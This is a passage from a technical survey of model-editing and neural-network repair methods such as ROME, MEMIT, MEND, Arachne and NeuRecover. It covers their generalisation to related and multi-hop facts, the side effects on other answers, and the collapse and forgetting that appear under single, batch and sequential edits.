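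On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts connected to them. Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This worked better than ROME on larger models, by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model.

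They also examined 200 of the questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits. The model gave its original answer to only 20.5% of them, avoided answering 45% with words such as "unknown", and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer to the rest. So when an edit fails to carry over to related facts, it often still changes the model's answers about them.

### Questions that combine several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Such questions are called multi-hop because each fact leads to the next.

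Zhong and colleagues collected chains of two to four Wikidata facts and kept only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. They replaced one or more facts in each chain with false ones and used ChatGPT to write three versions of each question. The test was generous because GPT-J had to answer only one of the three versions correctly. The table gives percentages for GPT-J on 3,000 chains, edited one at a time.

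| Method | Edited facts recalled | All facts in chain recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Before editing, GPT-J answered fewer than half of the questions, although it knew every fact they required, so it already had difficulty combining facts. Editing made this much worse. After MEMIT, the model could recall all the facts in 91.3% of the chains but answered only 7.0% of the questions. For the last column, the prompt included worked examples with the intermediate answers written out. This helped most with ROME, presumably because the model could first state the edited fact and then use that text to answer the question.

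Another test used real changes recorded in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT scored 0.3% on the multi-hop questions, and those edited with MEND scored 16.0%. With step-by-step prompts, the scores rose to 38.2% for MEND, 11.3% for ROME and 4.8% for MEMIT.

Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, stores the edits as text outside the model, as SERAC does. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and answers each. After each answer, a search program finds the most similar stored edit, and the model revises its answer if the two conflict. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 85.9% of the questions about real changes when it stored only the edit for the current question, but 30.7% when it stored all the edits. With GPT-3.5, a stronger model, it still correctly answered 85.5% with all of them stored.

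Trained editors can also learn to handle such questions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared editors on four models. ROME scored 20% to 25% on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, slightly below the unedited models. (An unedited model has no reason to give the new answers, so its score of about 25% probably comes from partial or lucky matches.) The paper's own editor, IBKE, compresses the fine-tuning gradient into a small vector before computing the weight change. It scored 48% to 56% after training on another dataset, and 89% to 95% when the training also included some MQuAKE questions. Adding MQuAKE questions also raised MEND's scores, from 38–47% to 73–79%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on similar questions, which PropMEND also depended on.

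### Letting the model write its own answer

The usual test of an edit uses teacher forcing, which checks the model's prediction of each token given the correct preceding tokens, instead of letting the model write a complete answer. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. The test program checks whether the model predicts "Wilhelm", then adds "Wilhelm" to the text whatever the model predicted, and checks whether it predicts "Conrad" next. A model that gets the first name wrong can still score two out of three. The test also ends after the last name, so it doesn't show what the model would have written next.

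*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced this procedure with the one researchers use for ordinary question answering. The model received an instruction and a question and wrote freely until it reached a normal stopping point. Another language model then judged the answer. For each model, the paper's dataset, QAEdit, contained only questions that the model had answered wrongly before editing. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for six editors on up to three models.

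| Dataset | Edited question: usual test | Edited question: free answer | Paraphrase: usual test | Paraphrase: free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

The main finding concerns reliability, which is success on the edited questions themselves. When the model had to write freely on zsRE and QAEdit, paraphrases scored only about four points lower than those questions. The CounterFact paraphrase scores are much lower than those in the ROME paper, partly because Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful whenever the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if the model would have written something else.

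Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the test at a time on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With no instruction in the prompt, letting Llama write freely instead of using teacher forcing lowered MEMIT's score only from 96.5% to 92.9%, as long as the program still cut the answer at the right length. When a language model judged the answers, letting Llama decide where to stop lowered the score from 88.6% to 46.1%. ROME showed the same pattern. Cutting the answer at the right length therefore inflated these scores far more than teacher forcing did.

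The extra text sometimes contradicted the answer, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and in other cases the model repeated the right name over and over. A model that keeps repeating the right name has learned something from the edit, though users would reasonably object to either output. The low scores therefore reflect both failure to store the fact and failure to stop writing.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

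Another kind of test checks whether an edited model gives the new answer when it shouldn't. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an edit that changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not". The paper also tests the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the positive one.

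They tested nine editors after 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. The table shows how often, in per cent, a Llama model edited with MEMIT gave the target answer. Only the first column of results should have high values.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |
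| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |

Liu and colleagues tested nine editors on four datasets. On three of the datasets, negating the prompts made much less difference than it should have. On the fourth, Wiki-Counterfact, every editor gave the target answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated prompts on the Llama model. The Wiki-Counterfact figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets.

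The way ROME and MEMIT work helps to explain the result. As with the Space Needle, the model's vector at "Darrieux" does not depend on the words that come after it. The edit changes a layer's output at that position, and the search for the new value does not require later layers to treat the negated prompt differently.

However, the comparison includes no unedited model, and language models often mishandle negation even without editing. Many of the edits are also false, so their negations, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", are true. A model that produces such a sentence may have kept some of its original knowledge.

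The second test asks the edited model to judge a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, a Qwen model gave the new answer to 93.4% of the original prompts but judged only 37.3% of the new statements true. On MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. Both judgement scores are below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The model usually rejected the statements it had just learned to complete, possibly because its original knowledge still influenced its judgement.

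Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, which forces a wrong output through a tiny change to the input. They argue that looking for the smallest effective change encourages similar shortcuts in the model. Their tests show that the new associations are often narrow, but don't show that searching for a small change causes this.

### Overfitting to the subject

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang et al., 2026) offers a more general explanation. An edit specifies the answer to one prompt, but countless sets of weights give that answer and differ on other prompts. The edit cannot determine which set is right, so the outcome depends on choices such as which layer to edit and how to search for the new value.

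MEMIT, for example, is supposed to make the model give o\* for one subject and one relation. An edited model could also do this by giving o\* whenever the subject appears. Ye and colleagues tested for this by asking the model about another relation of the edited subject, and about the same relation of another subject. The table shows how often the model gave o\* a higher probability than the correct answer.

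| Model | Same subject, other relation: before | After MEMIT | Other subject, same relation: before | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 70.3% | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 18.6% |

After an edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, a model with this kind of error would be likely to answer "Paris" when asked who designed the tower. The last two columns show much less damage to other subjects.

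Part of the cause was a learning rate of 0.5, inherited from ROME and MEMIT. At this rate, the gradient steps used to find the new value produce vectors much longer than the model's normal ones. A later step shortens them, but they remain outside the usual range. When Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.01, the vectors became normal and overfitting fell. This change worked better than MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT with three extra constraints to prevent overfitting. Some of the narrowness that Liu and colleagues attribute to the basic aim of editing may therefore come from an avoidable setting.

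### Multi-hop questions in a chat

Ye and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that edited models cannot use new facts in reasoning. Most earlier tests asked the model to complete a sentence with the final answer, but Ye and colleagues sent chat models multi-hop questions as ordinary messages, without special instructions. Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 5 for agreement with the edited fact, and the table gives the average on a scale of 0 to 100.

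| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

Most replies were either fully right or fully wrong. With ROME on Qwen, 56.7% received the top grade and 24.2% the lowest. Among the correct replies, 81.3% worked through the facts in order. Once the model has written the edited fact, the second step is ordinary reasoning from text, which stronger models do better. This would also explain why step-by-step prompts helped in MQuAKE.

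These results seriously weaken the claim that edits made by ROME and MEMIT are useless for reasoning. The edits still overfit, however, since the same MEMIT-edited models preferred the new object for most other questions about the subject. An edited chat model could answer a two-step question correctly and then give the same object when asked an unrelated question about the same person. Ye and colleagues also did not test negation.

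### What should follow from a changed fact

All these tests assume that someone knows the right answers after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often no one does. If a model is edited to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. One philosophical approach, due to David Lewis, is to choose the possible world most similar to the actual one where the edited claim is true, but people can reasonably disagree about which world that is.

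The consequences of more extreme edits are harder still to determine. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or the history of the solar system might have been different. Even a sensible edit can be uncertain in its effects. Adding the fact that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change the probability that the model assigns to it being venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The right change depends on the model's existing beliefs about other animals, and Hase and colleagues know of no editing test that takes these into account.

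To get definite answers, they built an artificial world from Wikidata facts and trained a small transformer on sentences about it. In this world, a person's place of education affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities according to the evidence, calculates what should follow from each edit:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose 80% of people from school A are architects, compared with 10% from school B. If the evidence gives a person a 98% chance of having attended A and a 2% chance of B, the probability that they are an architect is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 79%. If an edit raises the probability of B to 95% and lowers that of A to 5%, the probability of "architect" should fall to 13.5%.

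Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with rank-one weight changes. The edited transformer gave the new answer to every edited prompt. But when an edit should have changed the most probable answer to a dependent question, it gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. It also treated logically related sentences inconsistently, as it had before editing. The transformer had 83 million weights, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

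The Bayesian answers are right for that artificial world, where the chosen school determines the probabilities of each occupation, but they would not always be right in the real world. If a biographer discovers that a well-documented film producer attended a different university, the person is still a film producer. A benchmark can therefore have exact answers only after its designers decide which facts depend on which others, and that decision is part of the original problem.

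### Why labels are easier

Classifier repair mostly avoids this problem because correcting the network's output on one image doesn't change the right label for another. A foggy picture of a 3 is still a 3 after the repair, so people can label related images beforehand. Editing a false fact into a language model, by contrast, changes which answers count as right.

A milder version arises in the aircraft network, where Sotoudeh and Thakur had to choose between two permitted advisories and kept the one the network already ranked higher. This resembles Lewis's preference for the most similar world but is much easier to apply, because there are only two options and both are safe.

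The difference also depends on whether an edit is true. After a real change of prime minister, anyone can look up the new one's spouse. Most editing benchmarks replace true answers with false ones, so there are no real consequences to look up. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so these benchmarks may also overstate how well editors make the corrections people want. Using true edits would settle many of the disputed answers, but not all. Even if the new species really is a vertebrate, biologists may disagree about whether it is likely to be venomous.

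## Damage to behaviour that should not change

A correction should apply to related inputs and leave every other answer unchanged. When other answers change, the affected inputs tend to resemble the corrected one. Researchers have seen this in both image classifiers and language models, using quite different methods of changing the weights.

### Damage to near neighbours

When Sinitsin and colleagues edited an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, most of the drawdown fell on images from the edited image's original class. If an edit relabelled one photograph of a cat as a truck, for example, accuracy fell most on other photographs of cats. Editable training seemed to weaken this pattern, perhaps because the network learns to represent images so that an edit affects the rest of the class less.

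When Arachne repaired cats mistaken for dogs, just over half of the images that the network newly misclassified were dogs, a different class from the one being repaired. This is compatible with the result of Sinitsin and colleagues, whose edits usually moved an image out of its class and moved similar images with it. Sohn and colleagues instead moved misclassified cats back into the cat class, along with some dogs that the network represented similarly.

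Meng and colleagues made the same point about facts. An edit is most likely to damage facts about neighbouring subjects, so tests that use randomly drawn questions, such as those in zsRE, detect little of the damage. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Models edited with KnowledgeEditor and MEND then also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist.

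As the formulas for MEND and ROME show, a rank-one edit gives inputs with similar vectors similar changes, whether or not anyone wants them.

### How an average hides the damage

An average can hide damage to a small group of inputs. If a repair makes a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes get every image of one class wrong, those errors lower its overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

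Gains can also cancel losses, as they did when fine-tuning corrected a model's answers on 549 images and broke them on 452. And a test that counts right answers can't detect damage to an answer that was already wrong. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) checked 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to measure locality. A Llama model with 8 billion weights matched the reference answer on only about 33% of them before any edit.

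To detect damage from an edit, software engineers mainly count newly broken answers separately from newly corrected ones. Language-model researchers mostly look for harder questions or compare the full probability distributions before and after the edit.

### Using training history to protect correct answers

The 2019 version of Arachne chose weights by looking only at misclassified images, so it could easily choose weights that correct answers depended on. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, used the network's training history to avoid this. Their method, NeuRecover, needs a saved copy of the network from one epoch (one pass through the training data) before the end. It then chooses weights in three steps:

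1. It compares the two copies' answers on a set of images. Regressed images went from right to wrong in the last epoch, and improved images went from wrong to right.
2. For each weight in the fully connected layers, it computes how much the weight changed in that epoch. It also computes the gradient and the forward impact, once for regressed images and once for improved ones.
3. It lists the highest-ranking weights on each of these five measures, and combines the lists:

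chosen = (G_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ D) \ (G_imp ∩ F_imp)

G and F are the lists for gradient and forward impact, and D is the list of weights that changed most. The method keeps weights that changed a lot and matter for regressed images, unless they also matter for improved images.

A particle swarm then searches for new values, as in Arachne, but with a different fitness function:

fitness = (N_fixed/N_wrong + 1) / (L_wrong + 1) + α (N_kept/N_right + 1) / (L_right + 1)

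N_wrong and N_right are the numbers of misclassified and protected images given to the search. Arachne uses raw counts instead of these fractions, so its balance between correcting errors and protecting correct behaviour depends on how many images of each kind it is given. Suppose there are 500 misclassified images with an average loss of 3, and 200 protected images with an average loss of 0.1. A candidate patch corrects 250 of the 500 and lowers the average loss across all 500 to 1, but it breaks 20 of the protected images and raises the average loss across all 200 to 0.3. Arachne's fitness rises by about 82, which favours the patch. With α = 5, NeuRecover's fitness falls by about 1.3, which counts against it.

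Replacing Arachne's fitness function had the largest effect in Tokui and colleagues' experiments. When they restored it, the share of correct answers that the repair broke rose from 4.1% to 18.7% for a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10, and from 1.5% to 20.1% for a VGG19 classifier on Fashion-MNIST. When they instead let the repair change weights that mattered for improved images, the break rate rose for seven of nine classifiers, but by less. The training history helped, but it was not the main reason the method broke few correct answers.

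Tokui and colleagues also tested repairs that targeted a single kind of error, either cats mistaken for dogs or shirts mistaken for T-shirts. Each cell gives the share of errors on the target label that the method corrected, followed by the share of all correct answers that it made wrong.

| Classifier | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12.4% / 1.8% | 37.6% / 6.5% | 35.9% / 12.7% |
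| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6% / 0.5% | 33.2% / 3.7% | 17.3% / 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 5.9% / 2.0% | 49.4% / 23.7% | 9.4% / 8.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 layers | 8.2% / 0.5% | 19.1% / 2.9% | 22.5% / 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 2.0% / 0.3% | 9.5% / 0.7% | 15.3% / 2.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 2.0% / 0.2% | 70.3% / 15.7% | 9.2% / 2.3% |

NeuRecover broke the fewest correct answers in every row and corrected the fewest wrong ones. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it corrected about 16 of 339 misclassified cats and broke about 40 of 8,088 correct answers, while Arachne corrected about 112 and broke about 300. Arachne again damaged answers for the neighbouring label, dogs in one case and T-shirts in the other. Retraining spread new errors and corrections over many labels.

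When repairing errors of any kind, NeuRecover broke fewer answers than Arachne in 12 of 18 settings, but it lowered overall accuracy in 11 of them. Tokui and colleagues argue that such caution is useful where engineers have already inspected each known failure for safety. The engineers must repeat part of that work for every newly broken answer, even if average accuracy has improved.

### Sixteen repair methods compared

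*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, is the broadest comparison of classifier repair so far. From 36 published methods, the team selected 16 recent ones that they could reproduce, including editable training, REASSURE, Arachne and NeuRecover. They applied them to five image classifiers, from an 8-layer digit reader to a 249-layer network for ImageNet, and ran each method three times. They kept separate images for repair, selection and testing because some earlier papers had used test images to make or select a repair, which can inflate the results.

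Besides accuracy and the share of errors corrected, they measured three properties:

- **Robustness:** how often a small, deliberate distortion of an image turns a right answer into a wrong one.
- **Fairness:** how differently the classifier treats two groups, such as people of different races in photographs of faces.
- **Backward compatibility:** the share of all test images that the classifier got right before the repair and wrong after it.

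The table gives averages for methods that adjust the whole model, particular layers or particular neurons. The accuracy column gives the relative change.

| Level | Methods | Errors corrected | Accuracy | Images newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6 | 14.8% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | 6.0% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | 7.3% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

In 17 of the 80 pairings of method and classifier, the method couldn't run or lowered accuracy by more than 10%. In the other 63, only 11 repairs corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and 10 of those came from whole-model methods. No method was in the best group on every measure.

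HUDD, which retrains a network on representative failures, was among the best methods for accuracy but made the classifiers less robust. Refaeli and Katz's multi-layer repair worsened the fairness measure by 44% on photographs of faces. GenMuNN, which alters weights with a genetic algorithm, broke almost nothing but failed to correct any errors on four of the five classifiers.

Accuracy can stay the same even when a method breaks many correct predictions, and editable training is the clearest example. On a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey images, it corrected 36% of the errors, or about one test image in eight, but introduced new errors on about as many images. Accuracy stayed at about 65.5%, although about a quarter of the images had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

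The study also casts doubt on NeuRecover's advantage. On all three classifiers where NeuRecover worked, it broke more test images than Arachne did, for example 1.37% against 0.75% on CIFAR-10. This is probably because You and colleagues used the revised Arachne, which also uses correctly classified images to choose weights.

You and colleagues tried to reduce the side effects by keeping the original model and letting it vote with the repaired one. One version averages the two models' confidence scores. For the face classifier they analyse, voting reduced the damage to all three properties and kept accuracy fairly high. However, the user has to run both models, and the researchers acknowledge that voting reduces the side effects without addressing their cause.

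### A stricter test for edited facts

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about similar subjects but never mention the edited one. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) show in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that this omission can hide side effects. They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. If the text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

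The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, for example, one prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than the edited one.

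| Method | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact+ | GPT-J: CounterFact | GPT-J: CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning, ℓ∞ limit | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The extra sentence misleads even an unedited model, so only the additional loss counts as damage from the edit. On GPT-J with CounterFact+, that loss is 9 points for fine-tuning, 23 for MEMIT and 30 for ROME. On the ordinary benchmark, none of the three loses more than 4. The ranking reverses too, since limited fine-tuning had looked worst or joint worst and now does best. (It is still much weaker on paraphrases.)

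This result is unsurprising because ROME's key matches the subject's name wherever it appears in a text, so the new value enters the model's computation even when the question is about someone else.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models over every possible next token, to capture changes in the probabilities of words other than the two candidate answers. On GPT-J, adding the edited statement to the prompt raised this divergence about elevenfold for MEMIT, fivefold for ROME and by 60% for fine-tuning.

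### One edit that ruins a model

Some edits do far worse damage. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to apply each CounterFact edit separately to the unedited model, then measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. Of these single edits, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama-2-7b.

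In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to more than 184,000. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero. On two-choice questions about physical common sense, its accuracy fell from 75% to 52%, which is close to guessing.

Researchers had edited models with ROME for two years without reporting these collapses. Yang and colleagues suspect that the collapses were hidden because researchers tested on samples and reported averages. The 77 collapses on GPT-2 XL make up 0.35% of CounterFact's 21,919 records. Even if every collapsed model had answered all its neighbourhood questions wrongly, the average score would have fallen by less than 0.4 points.

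Checking edits one by one doesn't help if the test is too narrow. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, the model had a perfect locality score but a perplexity of 6,275. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, had a locality score of zero but left perplexity at its normal level.

The cause was partly a programming mistake. The formula for ROME's update divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which is always positive when both places hold the same key. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found that ROME's published code mixed two keys. One, k\*, was the average over texts with random words before the subject's name, and the other, k₀, came from the name with no words before it. The denominator then becomes k₀ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which can be close to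 zero.

In the small-matrix example from the account of ROME, C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1) and the correct denominator is 1.25, so the second row of the update is (0.2, 0.8). If k₀ were (1, −0.24), the denominator would be 0.01 and the row would be (25, 100). In GPT-2 XL, the average denominator was 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for other edits.

For most subjects, the two keys are so similar that the mistake does no harm. The exceptions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were nearly all single words at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw information from, and its internal vectors look very different from those of later tokens. Llama-2-7b avoids this problem because its tokenizer puts a special token first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, the model collapsed on these cases too. The 21 exceptions found in Llama-2-7b with the token in place involve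 names ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapses. On GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after any of these edits fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. However, the edits then succeeded only 5% of the time, because the test prompts still began with the subject and produced the other key. Putting random text before the prompt raised success to 100%, but only 17% of paraphrases gave the new answer. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently identified the inconsistent keys and released corrected code.

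### Changes that perplexity misses

Yang and colleagues recommend checking perplexity after each edit, since it closely tracks performance on other tasks and takes much less time to measure. It is a good alarm for collapse but can miss smaller changes. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, inserted 1,000 facts into GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text only rose from 17.8 to 17.9. (With ROME, perplexity rose to 44.5 on average.)

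Editing changed the answers' probabilities far more than swapping one answer for another would require. Before editing, the model gave the original answers an average probability of 0.05, since a sentence about a person or place can usually continue in many ways. It gave the new answers 0.61 after MEMIT and 0.87 after ROME. Ordinary text rarely mentions the edited subjects, so the change has little effect on perplexity.

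Holmov and colleagues then looked for traces that different edits have in common. They trained a single mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and keeping predictions close to the original model's. On GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the edited layer's weights reversed 82% of ROME edits not used in its training. For MEMIT, removing 4.5% of one layer's weights reversed 74% of edits.

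The old facts must therefore still be in the model in some form. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit writes an unusually strong signal at the subject's name, and that later attention layers pick up this signal over the original fact. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The new facts in their test involved the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask may work less well on other kinds of fact.

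*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example that fits this account. When an unedited model completed "Elon Musk was born in", its ten most likely next tokens included nothing associated with South Africa until layer 39, where "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", ranked eighth. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24.

Other damage can go unnoticed for similar reasons. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports that a series of MEMIT edits left accuracy intact but made the model's confidence less reliable as a sign of which answers were right. Researchers have also found that edits can weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) examines this problem in Llama-2-7b.

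## Making many edits to the same model

A model in use will need more than one correction, and there are two ways to make them. In batch editing, a single update contains many corrections. In sequential editing, updates are made one after another, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two can be combined, because each step of a sequence can be a batch. Sequential editing is closer to how mistakes are discovered, but it is harder because after 1,000 single-correction updates, the model must still give all 1,000 new answers and retain the rest of its earlier knowledge.

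### How one edit disturbs another

The small matrix from the account of ROME shows the problem. After one edit it was

W′ = [[1, 0], [0.2, 1.8]]

and returned (1, 2) for the key (1, 1), as required. As a side effect, its output for the key (0, 1) moved from (0, 1) to (0, 1.8). Suppose someone notices this and makes a second edit to restore the old output. The missing part of the value is (0, −0.8), and ROME's formula subtracts 0.8 from the last entry:

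W″ = [[1, 0], [0.2, 1]]

The second edit succeeds exactly, but the key (1, 1) now returns (1, 1.2) instead of (1, 2), so most of the first correction is lost. ROME protects the old keys summarised in C, which do not include the key of the first edit.

If we solve for both edits as a batch, the second row becomes (1, 1), and both keys return exactly the wanted values. But the output for the common key (1, 0) moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), whereas the two separate edits moved it only to (1, 0.2). A batch can stop edits from overwriting one another, but it may change the outputs for other inputs more than separate edits would.

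Side effects too small to notice can also add up. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated output 1% as far as it shifts its target. If these shifts are in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total is about 10% after 100 edits and 32% after 1,000. If they are all in the same direction, the total reaches 100% after 100 edits.

### Twenty repairs to one classifier

In the 2019 Arachne paper, Sohn and colleagues ran an early test of how damage accumulates when a classifier is repaired repeatedly. They imagined a deployed classifier that keeps misclassifying new images. To test this, they fully trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and split the 10,000 test images in half. They drew 20 misclassified images from one half and tried to correct the classifier's errors one at a time, keeping each successful patch before starting on the next. The other half was used to measure accuracy on unseen images.

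Arachne patched 15 of the 20 images, and no successful patch broke any of the 200 images it was meant to protect. But accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to 98.9%, and accuracy on the unseen half fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 unseen images for 15 corrections.

The protected sample was too small to reveal this damage. The 15 patches together broke 1.1% of the training images, or about 0.07% per patch on average. In a sample of 200 images, each patch would break 0.15 on average, so most patches would look harmless.

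Accuracy declined gradually but unevenly. The tenth repair, of a horse mistaken for an automobile, raised accuracy on unseen images by 0.28 points because it also corrected more than 30 other images while causing fewer new errors, mainly on deer. The eighteenth, of a deer mistaken for a bird, disrupted many classes and lowered accuracy by 0.64 points. Sohn and colleagues stress that there was no dramatic loss, but the test stopped at 20 attempts.

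### Larger batches

The first tests on language models used batches of edits. MEND computes a separate weight change for each edit and adds them together. Mitchell and colleagues trained and tested it on batches of up to 125 edits to BART, a question-answering model with 139 million weights, and compared it with editable training. They measured drawdown in percentage points.

| Edits at once | MEND: success | MEND: drawdown | Editable training: success | Editable training: drawdown |
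|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.2 | 99% | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.5 | 94% | 0.7 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 75 | 78% | 1.1 | 16% | 0.5 |
| 125 | 67% | 1.2 | 11% | 0.6 |

MEND's drawdown stopped growing at about 1 point, while its success rate kept falling. A likely reason is that MEND computes each change without accounting for the others. When the model answers one edited question, the other 124 changes also affect its answer.

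MEMIT computes all the edits in a batch together. Its formula includes the term K₁K₁ᵀ, which measures how much the new keys overlap, so the method can account for interference between edits. This helps to explain how it could insert up to 10,000 facts at once. But success on the inserted facts is weak evidence that the model's other abilities are intact. When Gu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model with MEND or MEMIT, performance on unrelated tasks mostly fell as the batch grew, even when the model was updated only once.

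### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Two studies published in January 2024 followed models through long sequences of edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits, with no subject repeated within a set. They applied the edits in each set one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. As the edits accumulated, they tested whether new edits worked, whether earlier edits still held, and how well the model did on four simple language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

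Models edited with MEND forgot earlier edits almost at once. Fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change kept working for each new fact, but the model soon retained only a handful of the old ones. ROME lasted longer and declined in two phases. At first nearly every new edit worked, while answers about neighbouring subjects, earlier edits and task performance slowly deteriorated. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost everything. New edits began to fail, and the model could no longer do any of the tasks.

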